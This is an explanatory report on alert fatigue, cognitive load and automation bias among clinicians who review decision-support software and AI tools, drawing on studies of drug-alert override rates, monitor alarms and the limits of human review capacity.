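# Cognitive load and alert fatigue in clinicians who oversee AI decision support

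## What does a clinician do when overseeing AI decision support?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. Hospital doctors in Leeds already had a program for diagnosing abdominal pain in 1971. The most familiar forms are prescription checks and reminders, while newer products use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate a patient's risk, read an image or write text. In nearly all of them, a clinician oversees the software by reviewing its output, and can reject or correct it. Hospitals rely on this oversight to catch the software's mistakes. It can fail when clinicians get so many warnings that they stop engaging with them (alert fatigue), or when their work already takes all their attention (a high cognitive load) and they check the output badly.

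### One shift

Consider a doctor on a medical ward. She is invented, but the items on her screen are ordinary ones.

A clinician opens a chart to look up a single result, and closes a reminder to update the patient's resuscitation status. When she orders a sedative for a man who already takes an opioid, an alert blocks the screen, warning that the two drugs together may sedate him too deeply. She has to cancel the order or click through. Later, another patient's deterioration score turns red, which means the software now rates that patient at high risk of sepsis. A chest X-ray arrives with a possible lung cancer marked. Her inbox contains a software-drafted reply to a patient's question, ready for her to send. At the end of the day, she has a stack of notes to approve, all written by an AI scribe, a program that records consultations and writes them up.

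These items come from three kinds of system. The pop-up comes from a fixed rule that a person wrote, such as "if the patient takes drug X and the doctor orders drug Y, show a warning." The rule fires whenever its condition is met, even if the warning isn't useful. *On the alert* (Coleman, van der Sijs and colleagues, 2013), a report from a workshop of European specialists, gives this same sedative-and-opioid warning as an example and points out that it is rather meaningless for a patient under anaesthetic.

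The deterioration score is a probability produced by a predictive model trained on past patients' records. Someone at the hospital or the vendor picks the level at which that probability triggers an alert. A lower level catches more of the patients who are deteriorating but also produces more false alarms. Software that reads scans works in much the same way. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) notes that diagnostic imaging software is regulated as a medical device, whereas hospitals often build their own risk scores and run them unregulated.

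A language model writes the reply and the notes. Any sentence can contain an error, and the text can leave out something important, so the clinician can't review it by agreeing or disagreeing with a single yes-or-no answer.

| What she sees | Kind of system | Her duty | One way it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction pop-up | Fixed rule | Respond to an alert | True in general, irrelevant to this patient |
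| Red deterioration score | Predictive model | Respond to an alert | The patient is stable |
| Marked chest X-ray | Predictive model | Respond to an alert and read the rest of the image | The mark is false, or a second lesion has none |
| Drafted reply | Language model | Approve finished work | Plausible advice that does not fit the patient |
| Consultation note | Language model | Approve finished work | Something the patient said is missing |

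The two duties in the table differ in what happens if the clinician does very little. The pop-up alert challenges a decision she has already made, and she can keep her own plan with one click. The software writes the consultation note before she has written anything, and one click makes its version the record. AHRQ, the US federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes this as a move from decision-maker to "AI reviewer", with the clinician as the final filter.

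Clinicians also approve notes drafted by AI scribes. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* that the doctor usually has to check the note from memory after the consultation, perhaps after seeing several similar patients. The scribe may have turned a tentative remark about treatment into a firm plan, with nothing in the note to mark the change.

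All five items are cases of what engineers call a human in the loop. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* defines this as a person reviewing the output and deciding whether and how to use it. The paper distinguishes this from a human on the loop, where the software acts first and staff review selected actions afterwards, or cases the software escalated because they met a preset test of uncertainty. In silent deployment, the software runs in the background and nobody treating patients sees the output.

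How closely a clinician needs to oversee AI depends partly on the stakes. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, suggests that an audit after the fact may be enough for administrative tasks, whereas diagnosis and treatment need stronger checks beforehand. Agentic systems, which carry out several steps of a task by themselves, give the clinician more to review. According to *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, she may need to know what the system has already done, what it will do next and how to stop it, as well as whether its advice is sound.

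### Overrides, fatigue and bias

A clinician overrides an alert by going ahead without doing what it advises. For prescriptions, Coleman and colleagues define an override as proceeding without adjusting or cancelling the order. Clinicians override most drug alerts, and an override can be right or wrong. An anaesthetist is right to click past a sedation warning, but a ward doctor who does the same for a frail patient may be making a serious mistake. The computer's log records both in the same way.

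Overriding an AI tool can be harder than accepting its output. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while the AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output may mean an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means documenting the reasons and reassuring the patient, and the doctor may be liable for a late cancer diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right. Because this involves much more work and risk than dismissing a drug pop-up with one click, a tired doctor might well order the biopsy.

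Alert fatigue has no settled definition. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on AHRQ's patient-safety website, describes busy workers who become desensitised to safety alerts and so ignore them or fail to respond properly. Coleman and colleagues call it a mental state that results when alerts consume too much time and mental energy. PSNet's description is largely about behaviour, which a computer can log, unlike the mental state Coleman and colleagues describe. Both descriptions involve a loss of proper engagement with alerts, caused by too many of them or too many irrelevant ones. This report uses the term in that sense, which is distinct from tiredness at the end of a shift.

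In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two mechanisms that might cause alert fatigue. The first is cognitive overload. Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on a person's limited working memory and attention, and a clinician is overloaded when she receives more information than she has the time or mental resources to sort into relevant and irrelevant. The second is desensitisation, in which her response to a signal weakens because she has met it many times before. Both can operate at once, but they call for different remedies. An overloaded doctor needs fewer useless alerts or less work, while a desensitised one might respond again if the alert looked new.

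Alerts do not always add to clinicians' load. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one participant wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because doctors spend so much of the day tracking results themselves. The same participant saw no use for a resuscitation reminder when opening a chart "with a very specific goal". Some staff reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they had never relied on them. Clinicians may therefore ignore an alert because they are fatigued, because they formed a low opinion of alerts long ago, or because they rightly judge that they don't need it.

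Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals, adds that people may do so even when the output contradicts other evidence or their own judgement. AHRQ lists a related problem, automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system, especially a highly reliable one. Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" when people detect fewer rare events the longer they watch. AHRQ uses it more loosely, for clinicians who grow less watchful over time because the AI seldom errs.

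Alert fatigue leads doctors to dismiss correct warnings, whereas automation bias leads them to accept wrong outputs. An unmarked scan counts as an output here, since the missing mark can falsely reassure the doctor. The same doctor can make both errors in one afternoon, and overload can make each more likely. AHRQ notes that people over-rely on automation particularly under time pressure or high workload, and these conditions also make it hardest to sort good alerts from bad ones. A doctor who is short of time takes the quickest action available, which is to dismiss a pop-up or sign a finished note.

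General advice about trust is rather unhelpful, because a doctor who resolves to trust the software more will heed more of its correct warnings and also sign more of its wrong notes. The compliance guide recommends "calibrated trust", neither reflexive dismissal nor blind acceptance. That is surely the right aim, but she can only calibrate her trust case by case, and each case takes attention.

### Bedside alarms

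Hospitals have seen a version of this problem with bedside monitors, where it is called alarm fatigue. A monitor in intensive care sounds or displays an alarm when a vital sign stays outside its set range for a few seconds, or when an algorithm detects a change in heart rhythm. A patient can trigger an alarm by brushing their teeth.

In 2010 the American press reported the death of a patient whose monitor had raised several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recount the case in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*. They recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, throughout March 2013, and counted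 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per occupied bed per day.

The audible alarm count is easy to confuse with the total. PSNet's primer does this when it equates the two million alarms with 187 warnings per patient per day. Dividing the full total by the same number of occupied beds gives about 1,250 per patient per day. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites roughly 820 device alarms per intensive care patient per day, and as many as 1,503. Such counts are hard to interpret without knowing whether they include silent messages.

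Drew's team also had four nurse scientists examine 12,671 alarms of six heart-rhythm types, and they judged 88.8% of them false. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, was therefore about 11%. One patient with an unusually faint heart signal produced 45% of the alarms in that sample, so the figure does not describe a typical bed. Even correct alarms often required no treatment. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself, the monitors correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes lethal rhythm, 168 times. Only 12 of those episodes, all life-threatening, lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment.

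A nurse who learns from experience that most alarms mean nothing is correct, but that expectation will be wrong on those 12 occasions. In *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review of 32 publications, Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) describe this as the "crying wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms reduce staff's confidence in alarms until they disregard a real one. Drew and colleagues counted alarms and judged their accuracy, but did not measure how often staff failed to respond.

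The same concern later arose about computer systems in the rest of the hospital. PSNet observes that people rarely discussed alert fatigue before electronic health records became widespread, and that they now regard it as a major unintended consequence of computerisation. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, argue for distinguishing monitor alarms from decision-support alerts. A monitor alarm reports a measured bodily state, a loose sensor or a technical fault, and someone must look at the patient or the equipment, whereas a decision-support alert comes from a rule, an order, an entry in the record or a predictive model, and someone must make or revise a decision. False signals may well lead clinicians to disregard both kinds, but the figures for monitor alarms do not apply to decision-support alerts.

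### Review capacity

Human review adds safety only if the reviewer has the time and attention to do it. Review capacity is the number of outputs a reviewer can check properly in the time available. In a hypothetical example, a doctor has half an hour to review 20 consultation notes drafted by an AI scribe, and she needs three minutes to check each one against her memory and the orders she placed. Her review capacity is 10 notes, so she can either check 10 properly and sign the rest unread, or give each of the 20 half the time it needs. Either way, the record will show 20 reviewed notes. A more accurate scribe would make fewer errors in the notes she skims, but her capacity would stay at 10 unless checking became quicker.

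Toro-Tobon objects that regulators who rely on clinician review assume clinicians have attention to spare, when it is already stretched to its limit. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who name four conditions for real oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. A hospital can grant authority in a policy document, but the time for assessment has to come out of someone's working day.

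Others criticize clinician oversight more bluntly. In a Lancet viewpoint quoted in *Who's really in the loop* (2026), a post on the HIFA health-information forum, Abulibdeh and colleagues write that review often collapses into "superficial reviews and cursory approvals". Preston and colleagues call clinician oversight a fragile safeguard. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter had already questioned the reliance on human watchfulness in a JAMA commentary, the subject of PSNet's *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024). These commentaries and viewpoints draw on research into automation in general and a small number of studies of clinical AI. They make a plausible case that review capacity is scarce, but they don't measure how much of it a working clinician has.

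## How often are alerts dismissed, and is that a mistake?

Researchers have not measured review capacity directly, but for more than twenty years they have counted how often prescribers override drug alerts. Almost all of these counts come from fixed-rule systems that check prescriptions. They apply to the pop-up on the ward doctor's screen, but provide very little evidence about her deterioration scores or drafted notes.

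### Override rates

The most quoted figure is that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. It comes from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, whose search stopped at the end of 2004. Nine of the 17 publications they found gave numbers, and four of those nine came from Boston. Some rates fell well below the range. At a hospital in Birmingham, doctors overrode 27% of alerts about serious overdoses but 93% of alerts about minor drug interactions. Later authors have sometimes repeated the range carelessly. For example, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events and improve patient safety* credits it to a different team and applies it to interaction alerts alone.

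Override rates have tended to rise in studies that followed the same hospitals over time. In one of the Boston studies in the 2006 review, the rate rose from about 50% to 75% in five years. In *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records*, Topaz, Seger and colleagues analysed 611,192 allergy alerts about inpatients at two large Boston hospitals. Doctors overrode 83.3% of the alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013.

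The growing share of opioid alerts can explain very little of such a rise. Opioids accounted for 48% of the alerts in this study, compared with 39% in 2002 at one of the two hospitals, but doctors overrode opioid alerts only slightly more often than alerts in general (88.7% against 86.3%).

The newest pooled estimate, for drug-interaction alerts, is an override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). It comes from *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that had not yet passed peer review. A peer-reviewed analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90% (interval 85% to 95%).

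I don't think the gap between the two averages means much, because neither describes a typical hospital. Rates in the individual studies O'Sullivan and colleagues collected ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The 2024 analysis reports an I² of 100%, which means practically all of the variation between its studies reflected real differences rather than chance.

Part of that variation comes from the design of the alerts. Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate with a Minimally Interruptive Clinical Decision Support*, studied a Seoul hospital where alerts appear as a line of text under the order and the doctor can keep typing. Doctors overrode 61.9% of 2.7 million alerts, although the rate began to climb after about a year. By contrast, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts in two Saudi Arabian hospitals* reports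 that clinicians overrode 95% of some 4.4 million alerts. The software in those hospitals produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients.

The override rate also depends on how an override is defined. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed the charts behind 382 alerts in the Seoul hospital's emergency department. The computer log counted 182 of these as accepted because the doctor had changed or removed the order. In many cases, though, the doctor had ordered the same thing again within 48 hours. Counting those cases as overrides brought the rate in the sample to 92.9%, which means that at least 155 of the 182 alerts logged as accepted were overrides.

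That 92.9% does not replace the earlier 61.9%, because Park and colleagues deliberately chose alerts that doctors often overrode, and the hospital had changed its drug database in the meantime. Still, the repeat orders show that a log can seriously undercount overrides.

Researchers can watch prescribers respond to alerts instead of relying on alert logs. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed prescribers on three cardiology wards at an English hospital and found that they overrode 69% of 199 alerts.

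### Why most alerts are false

Dismissal rates this high can be reasonable if few of the alerts are correct. Suppose a predictive model screens 1,000 patients for a condition that 2% of them have. It flags 80% of the patients who have the condition (its sensitivity) and gives no alert for 90% of those who don't (its specificity).

Of 1,000 patients, 20 have the condition, and the model flags 16 of them. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 980, which is 98 people. The clinician therefore receives 114 alerts, of which 16 are true, so the positive predictive value is 16/114, or about 14%.

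The general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Here PPV is the positive predictive value and prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. Most alerts are false because healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among the healthy produces many false alerts. A vendor could truthfully claim that this model classifies 90% of patients correctly, even though 86% of its alerts are wrong.

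The table varies the example, keeping sensitivity at 80%.

| Patients with the condition, per 1,000 | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 20 | 95% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 20 | 98.4% | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 200 | 90% | 160 | 80 | 67% |

Halving the error rate among healthy patients, from 10% to 5%, still leaves three false alerts for every true one. For half its alerts to be correct, the model would need a specificity of about 98.4%. Better sensitivity would barely help. With the original 10% error rate, a model that caught all 20 patients with the condition would still raise 98 false alerts, and only 17% of its alerts would be correct. The bottom row shows the original model on a ward where the condition is ten times as common and two in three alerts are correct. A hospital that buys a model because it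 performed well on very sick patients may therefore find it far less reliable on an ordinary ward.

Fixed rules have the same problem, because many drug combinations would harm only a small minority of the patients who take them.

Allergy alerts are also often based on poor records. The second most common specific reaction in the Boston alerts was gastrointestinal upset, which is usually a side effect, and only about a third of all the listed reactions could have involved the immune system. Only 12.2% of the alerts fired because the doctor had ordered the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. Most fired because the new drug belonged to the same group as the listed one.

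Wrong allergy entries are also hard to get rid of. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of patients whose skin tests had shown no penicillin allergy. Of the 55 who returned to the medical centre within a year, 20 had the allergy on their record again without proper grounds.

The share of drug alerts that are false depends on what counts as false. In two studies in the 2006 review, it was 36.5% and 39%. Van der Sijs and colleagues consider an alert appropriate if it is correct and current for the patient, even if it isn't useful. Park and colleagues applied a stricter test, requiring an alert to suit the patient's condition and help the doctor prescribe, and found that 92.7% of their alerts failed it. Both definitions are defensible, but a hospital that wants to know how much of its clinicians' attention it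 is wasting should use the stricter one.

### Crying wolf

In laboratory experiments, human-factors researchers have found that people tend to match their response rate to an alarm's reliability. If an alarm is right once in ten times, for example, people respond to it about once in ten. Michels and colleagues describe this "cry wolf" effect for bedside monitors.

Suppose a doctor does this with the 114 alerts from the first example and cannot tell true alerts from false ones. She responds to 16 alerts (14%) and dismisses 98. About 84 of the dismissed alerts are false, so she is right to dismiss 86% of them. This is sensible on average and saves her a lot of fruitless checking. But her 16 responses will include only about two of the 16 sick patients, and she will have dismissed the alerts for the other 14.

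For a clinician who cannot tell the alerts apart, the best policy is to check all of them or none, rather than matching. She needs about seven checks to find each true case. If the condition is a heart attack and a check takes a minute, she should check all 114. If it is mild nausea and a check takes 15 minutes, she should probably check none. Checking only some makes sense only if she can pick out the alerts that are more likely to be true.

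Clinicians can, to some extent, tell which alerts are warranted. When doctors in the Boston hospitals ordered Percocet, a painkiller that contains the opioid oxycodone, for patients with a recorded Percocet allergy, they overrode 37% of the alerts. When they ordered hydromorphone, a different opioid, for patients with the same recorded allergy, they overrode about 95%. They were clearly either taking in something about the alert or already knew the patient well enough to judge it. In a New York study in the 2006 review, doctors overrode 68% of all alerts about doses for patients with kidney disease, but 48% of the correct ones.

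Still, overriding 48% of correct alerts is not reassuring. A high overall rate of appropriate responses can hide such errors, as it did in a study from Seoul. Park and colleagues judged that doctors had responded appropriately to 92.4% of the 382 alerts, mostly by ignoring irrelevant ones. Only 28 alerts were clinically relevant, and doctors responded inappropriately to 15 of those. The exact proportion is uncertain because the numbers are small and the reviewers often disagreed about whether a response was appropriate. But frequent errors on relevant alerts are what one would expect from doctors who have learned, correctly, that nearly every alert is irrelevant.

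*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* suggests that after enough false alerts, clinicians can start overriding automatically and overlook true ones. These override counts can't show whether that happened, because a doctor who overrides a relevant alert may have clicked from habit or may have read it and misjudged it.

### When experts judge the overrides

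To find out whether overrides are mistakes, researchers ask pharmacists or doctors to review patients' charts and judge the overrides by criteria drawn from guidelines and published data. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of overrides. The share that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

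One of the largest of these studies, by Karen Nanji and colleagues, examined 157,483 outpatient alerts on about two million medication orders. It classified 53% of the overrides as appropriate, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. Poly and colleagues list the study's override rate as 52.6%. Together these figures imply that about a quarter of all the alerts were overridden inappropriately.

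The results for particular types of alert are more informative. The table shows some of them, along with results from two intensive care studies by Wong and colleagues, all as Poly and colleagues report them. A renal alert advises the doctor to change a drug or dose because the patient's kidneys work poorly.

| Setting | Type of alert | Override rate | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
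| Outpatients (Nanji) | Allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Outpatients (Nanji) | Renal | 78.0% | 12% |
| Outpatients (Nanji) | Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% |
| Outpatients (Nanji) | Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |
| Intensive care, 2009–2011 (Wong) | Allergy | 46.3% | 94% |
| Intensive care, 2009–2011 (Wong) | Renal | 74.4% | 27% |
| Intensive care, 2016–2017 (Wong) | Allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Intensive care, 2016–2017 (Wong) | Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82% |
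| Intensive care, 2016–2017 (Wong) | Renal | 97.1% | 87.5% |

Outpatient doctors overrode allergy alerts and renal alerts at almost exactly the same rate, but reviewers thought 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate and only 12% of the renal ones. A manager who saw only the override rates would wrongly conclude that the two kinds of alert were performing equally badly.

Overrides of renal alerts were even less often appropriate in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017). Becker's Hospital Review reports that reviewers judged about 60% of all overrides appropriate, but only 2.2% of the renal ones. It also gives the study's override rate as 73.3%, whereas Poly and colleagues give 46.2%. The higher figure covers only allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, while the lower one apparently covers every type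 in the study. Comparing either figure with another hospital's could easily mislead if the two cover different types of alert.

Reviewers in American studies generally judge allergy overrides appropriate. AHRQ PSNet summarises a study of more than 150,000 allergy warnings in which independent reviewers judged over 96% of overrides appropriate, often because the patient had already taken the drug safely. But in the Saudi hospitals, allergy alerts were among those that clinicians most often overrode inappropriately. I wouldn't expect the same result everywhere, since much depends on how accurate a hospital's allergy lists are and how broadly it writes its alert rules.

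The most worrying allergy figure comes from Boston, where doctors overrode 74.1% of alerts about a potentially life-threatening reaction recorded for the exact drug they were ordering. Many of those records were probably wrong or out of date. At the one hospital with data on reasons, doctors explained half of all allergy overrides by saying the patient had tolerated the drug before. But when Topaz and colleagues excluded overrides where the doctor reported past tolerance or no allergy, the pattern for potentially life-threatening reactions looked much the same. They did not review charts, so they could not tell how many of these overrides were dangerous.

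Expert judgements also have weaknesses. Reviewers in the studies that Poly and colleagues collected agreed closely, with kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. But the reviewers were applying criteria they had settled beforehand, so their agreement shows that they applied the criteria consistently, not that the criteria were right. In Seoul, the kappa for doctors' responses was only 0.28.

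The reasons clinicians give for dismissing alerts are also weak evidence. A common one is "will monitor", which O'Sullivan and colleagues say offers little insight into alert fatigue. Some Boston doctors typed only a single letter in the box for their reason.

More fundamentally, reviewers judge the decision and can't see how the clinician reached it. If a doctor dismisses an irrelevant alert without reading it, reviewers will count the override as appropriate, even though the doctor was right only by luck. In a survey that van der Sijs and colleagues describe, 22% of British general practitioners admitted overriding drug interaction warnings without checking them. A hospital where reviewers approve of 95% of overrides could therefore still have a serious problem with alert fatigue.

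Accepting an alert can also be a mistake. Van der Sijs and colleagues point out that a doctor who cancels or changes a good prescription because of a false alert may create a medication error. Studies that examine only overrides miss these cases.

### Harm to patients

Very few studies have followed patients after an override. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed reported clinical outcomes. In the three studies of this kind that van der Sijs and colleagues found, adverse events followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overridden alerts. Many of these events were side effects of drugs that the patient needed anyway. Two of the three studies counted preventable events, which followed 0.8% of overrides in one study and none in the other.

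Even at a rate of 0.8%, a group of clinics whose doctors override 1,000 alerts a month would have about eight preventable adverse events a month. The other 992 overrides would lead to no preventable harm, so doctors seldom learn from experience that overriding is risky.

Poly and colleagues report more harm. Five of their 23 studies looked at adverse drug events, and in their table they mark all five as showing an increase after inappropriate overrides. Three of these are Wong and colleagues' studies of intensive care, where an increase is plausible because patients are very ill and a wrong dose can do damage quickly. The other two are the Boston studies for which van der Sijs and colleagues reported preventable events after 0.8% of overrides in one and after none in the other. I don't see how a study with no preventable events could show that inappropriate overrides caused more of them,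 so I'd treat that entry with suspicion. Légat and colleagues, who looked only at allergy alerts, found a single study of outcomes, in which harm from overrides was infrequent.

It is also unclear how much harm the alerts prevent when clinicians heed them. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review of research up to the end of 2024, calls the effect of interaction-checking software on patient outcomes "unproven". If heeding an alert brings little benefit on average, overriding it can't do much harm on average, although it may seriously harm a particular patient.

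The best-known case of harm from dismissed alerts happened in 2013 at the University of California, San Francisco, where a teenage patient received about 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic. Robert Wachter describes the case in *The Digital Doctor*. The doctor typed a dose in milligrams into a field set to milligrams per kilogram, so the software multiplied it by the patient's weight. She dismissed the overdose warning that followed, and a pharmacist who checked the order also dismissed a warning. The teenager had a seizure but survived. PSNet attributes the overdose largely to colleagues' advice to the doctor to "just ignore the alerts".

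This case shows that clinicians can dismiss a correct warning about a huge overdose, and that a second professional may not catch the mistake. Hospitals often rely on a pharmacist's check as a separate safeguard. But a pharmacist who sees as many false alerts as the doctor has the same reason to ignore them, so the two checks are less independent than they seem.

One case can't show how often this happens. People heard about this one because a patient was injured, while the thousands of dismissed alerts that did no harm drew little attention. The case also can't establish that alert fatigue was the cause. The doctor was following advice, which a newcomer could do on her first day, before she had seen enough alerts to tire of them. The design of the dose field also made the original mistake easy to make. Fewer alerts might have prevented the injury, but so might a screen that made the units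 obvious or a dose limit that the doctor could not override.

Larger counts of harm have a similar limitation. PSNet cites a 2011 Boston Globe investigation that attributed more than 200 deaths over five years to staff failing to respond to alarms from patient monitors. These were bedside alarms rather than decision support alerts, and we can't calculate the risk of ignoring an alarm without knowing how many alarms staff ignored safely.

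### The same rate on two wards

An override rate of 90% can occur whether doctors read every alert or none. Two hypothetical wards each receive 100 drug alerts in a week, of which 10 are relevant. On the first ward, doctors read every alert, accept the 10 relevant ones and override the other 90. On the second, doctors have stopped reading the alerts and accept 10 more or less at random, so on average they accept one relevant alert and miss nine.

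Setting a target for the override rate would not help. Van der Sijs and colleagues mention a proposal that hospitals should tolerate a rate of at most 40%, but note that the figure was never explained. Unless the hospital switched off nearly all the irrelevant alerts, doctors on the first ward could meet that target only by following at least 50 of them, and some patients would go without a drug they needed.

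A chart review would find the nine missed alerts on the second ward but would not explain why the doctors there had stopped reading alerts. They might have been fatigued, short of time or, like the doctor in San Francisco, doing what their colleagues had told them.

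## Do clinicians stop responding from overload or from repetition?

Cognitive overload and desensitisation, the two mechanisms that might cause alert fatigue, should produce different patterns in a hospital's logs. An overloaded doctor should respond less during visits that bring many alerts or complicated patients, and recover when the next visit is simpler. A desensitised doctor should respond well to a new alert at first, then less and less as the months pass, even when her clinic is quiet.

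### What each explanation predicts

Overload depends on the limits of working memory, which holds the few pieces of information a person is using. A doctor writing a prescription may have a kidney result, a dose and her next task in mind. An interruptive alert makes her read and think about something else, and she may forget part of what she was holding. One junior doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described "holding six pieces of information in my head" and losing two of them to an interruption. Each further alert draws on the same limited attention, until she starts dismissing alerts without working out which ones matter.

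Clinicians can become desensitised to alerts through repeated exposure alone, even when they have attention to spare. Desensitisation builds up over weeks or months, whereas the vigilance decrement sets in during a single spell of watching. Distrust caused by false alarms also builds up over time, so a slow decline in responses doesn't prove desensitisation.

Baysari and colleagues (2017), in *Alert override as a habitual behavior*, propose a third explanation, that overriding becomes a habit which a cue in the doctor's surroundings triggers with little conscious intention. The habit depends on how often she has dismissed the alert rather than how often she has seen it. A doctor who had seen an alert 50 times and acted on it every time would have a habit of acting on it.

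| Explanation | When response should fall | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | More alerts or harder patients in the same visit | Fewer alerts or simpler work |
| Desensitisation | More time since the alert's launch | An alert that looks new, or a spell without it |
| Habit | More past dismissals by the same doctor | A change to the screen or routine that triggers the click |

### A million reminders in New York

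Ancker and colleagues tested the overload and desensitisation explanations using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians. The 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners worked for a network of health centres serving poorer patients in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, they received 1,266,325 reminders, such as prompts for a flu vaccine or a diabetes test, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The researchers counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the suggested set of orders. A typical clinician accepted about one reminder in five.

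Nobody had validated a way to measure overload from such records, so the team devised its own. They measured the amount of work by each clinician's number of patients and visits per year, and its complexity by the average number of alerts per visit and illnesses per patient. They could not judge a million alerts by hand, so they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative ones. A repeat was an alert that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. Repeats made up 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of her drug alerts (the paper's abstract swaps the two figures).

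Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%) and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. Clinicians with sicker patients also accepted fewer reminders, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for other factors. The number of visits per year was not associated with acceptance.

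The 30% is a relative fall, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders when she gets three per visit would accept 14% if she got four. She would accept 0.56 reminders per visit instead of 0.60, so the fourth reminder would not increase the number she accepts. Either a fixed review capacity or good judgement would produce roughly this result. If the fourth reminder were always useless and she always ignored it, she would still accept 0.60 per visit, but her acceptance rate would fall from 20% to 15%. This relative fall of 25% is well inside the study's margin of error.

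A smaller study that Ancker and colleagues cite provides better evidence for overload. Experts reviewed patients' charts to find inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts for warfarin, a blood thinner. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. Good judgement can't explain this association, because the experts thought these overrides were wrong.

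Another weakness of the New York result is that cause and effect could run backwards. A reminder about an overdue test presumably keeps appearing until someone orders the test, so a clinician who ignores reminders will see more of them per visit and more repeats. The analysis can't rule this out, because it used one average per clinician and compared clinicians with each other. These averages also can't show whether the same clinician responds less in a crowded visit than in a quiet one, as the overload explanation implies.

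One finding goes against the overload explanation. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, at nearly twice the rate for each additional drug alert. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured factor, such as patients who take many medicines. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit also accepted more drug alerts. If unmeasured differences between clinicians can produce these results, they could also account for some of the 30%.

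The study found that workload had no effect, but it measured workload by visits per year, which is a poor indicator of how busy someone is. A clinician who works two frantic days a week may see fewer patients in a year than a colleague who works five calm ones. The records also contained nothing about interruptions, noise or time pressure, so the study doesn't show whether being rushed on a given day affects how clinicians respond.

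The drug alerts add little evidence because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left the rate almost no room to fall. Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug alert, but both rates were very low (0.9% and 0.2%). A higher share of repeats was again associated with lower acceptance, but this could be due to chance.

It is also unclear which explanation the finding about repeats supports. Ancker and colleagues counted repeats towards overload because a repeated alert gives the clinician no new information and still takes effort to dismiss. But repeated exposure to the same signal is also the condition for desensitisation.

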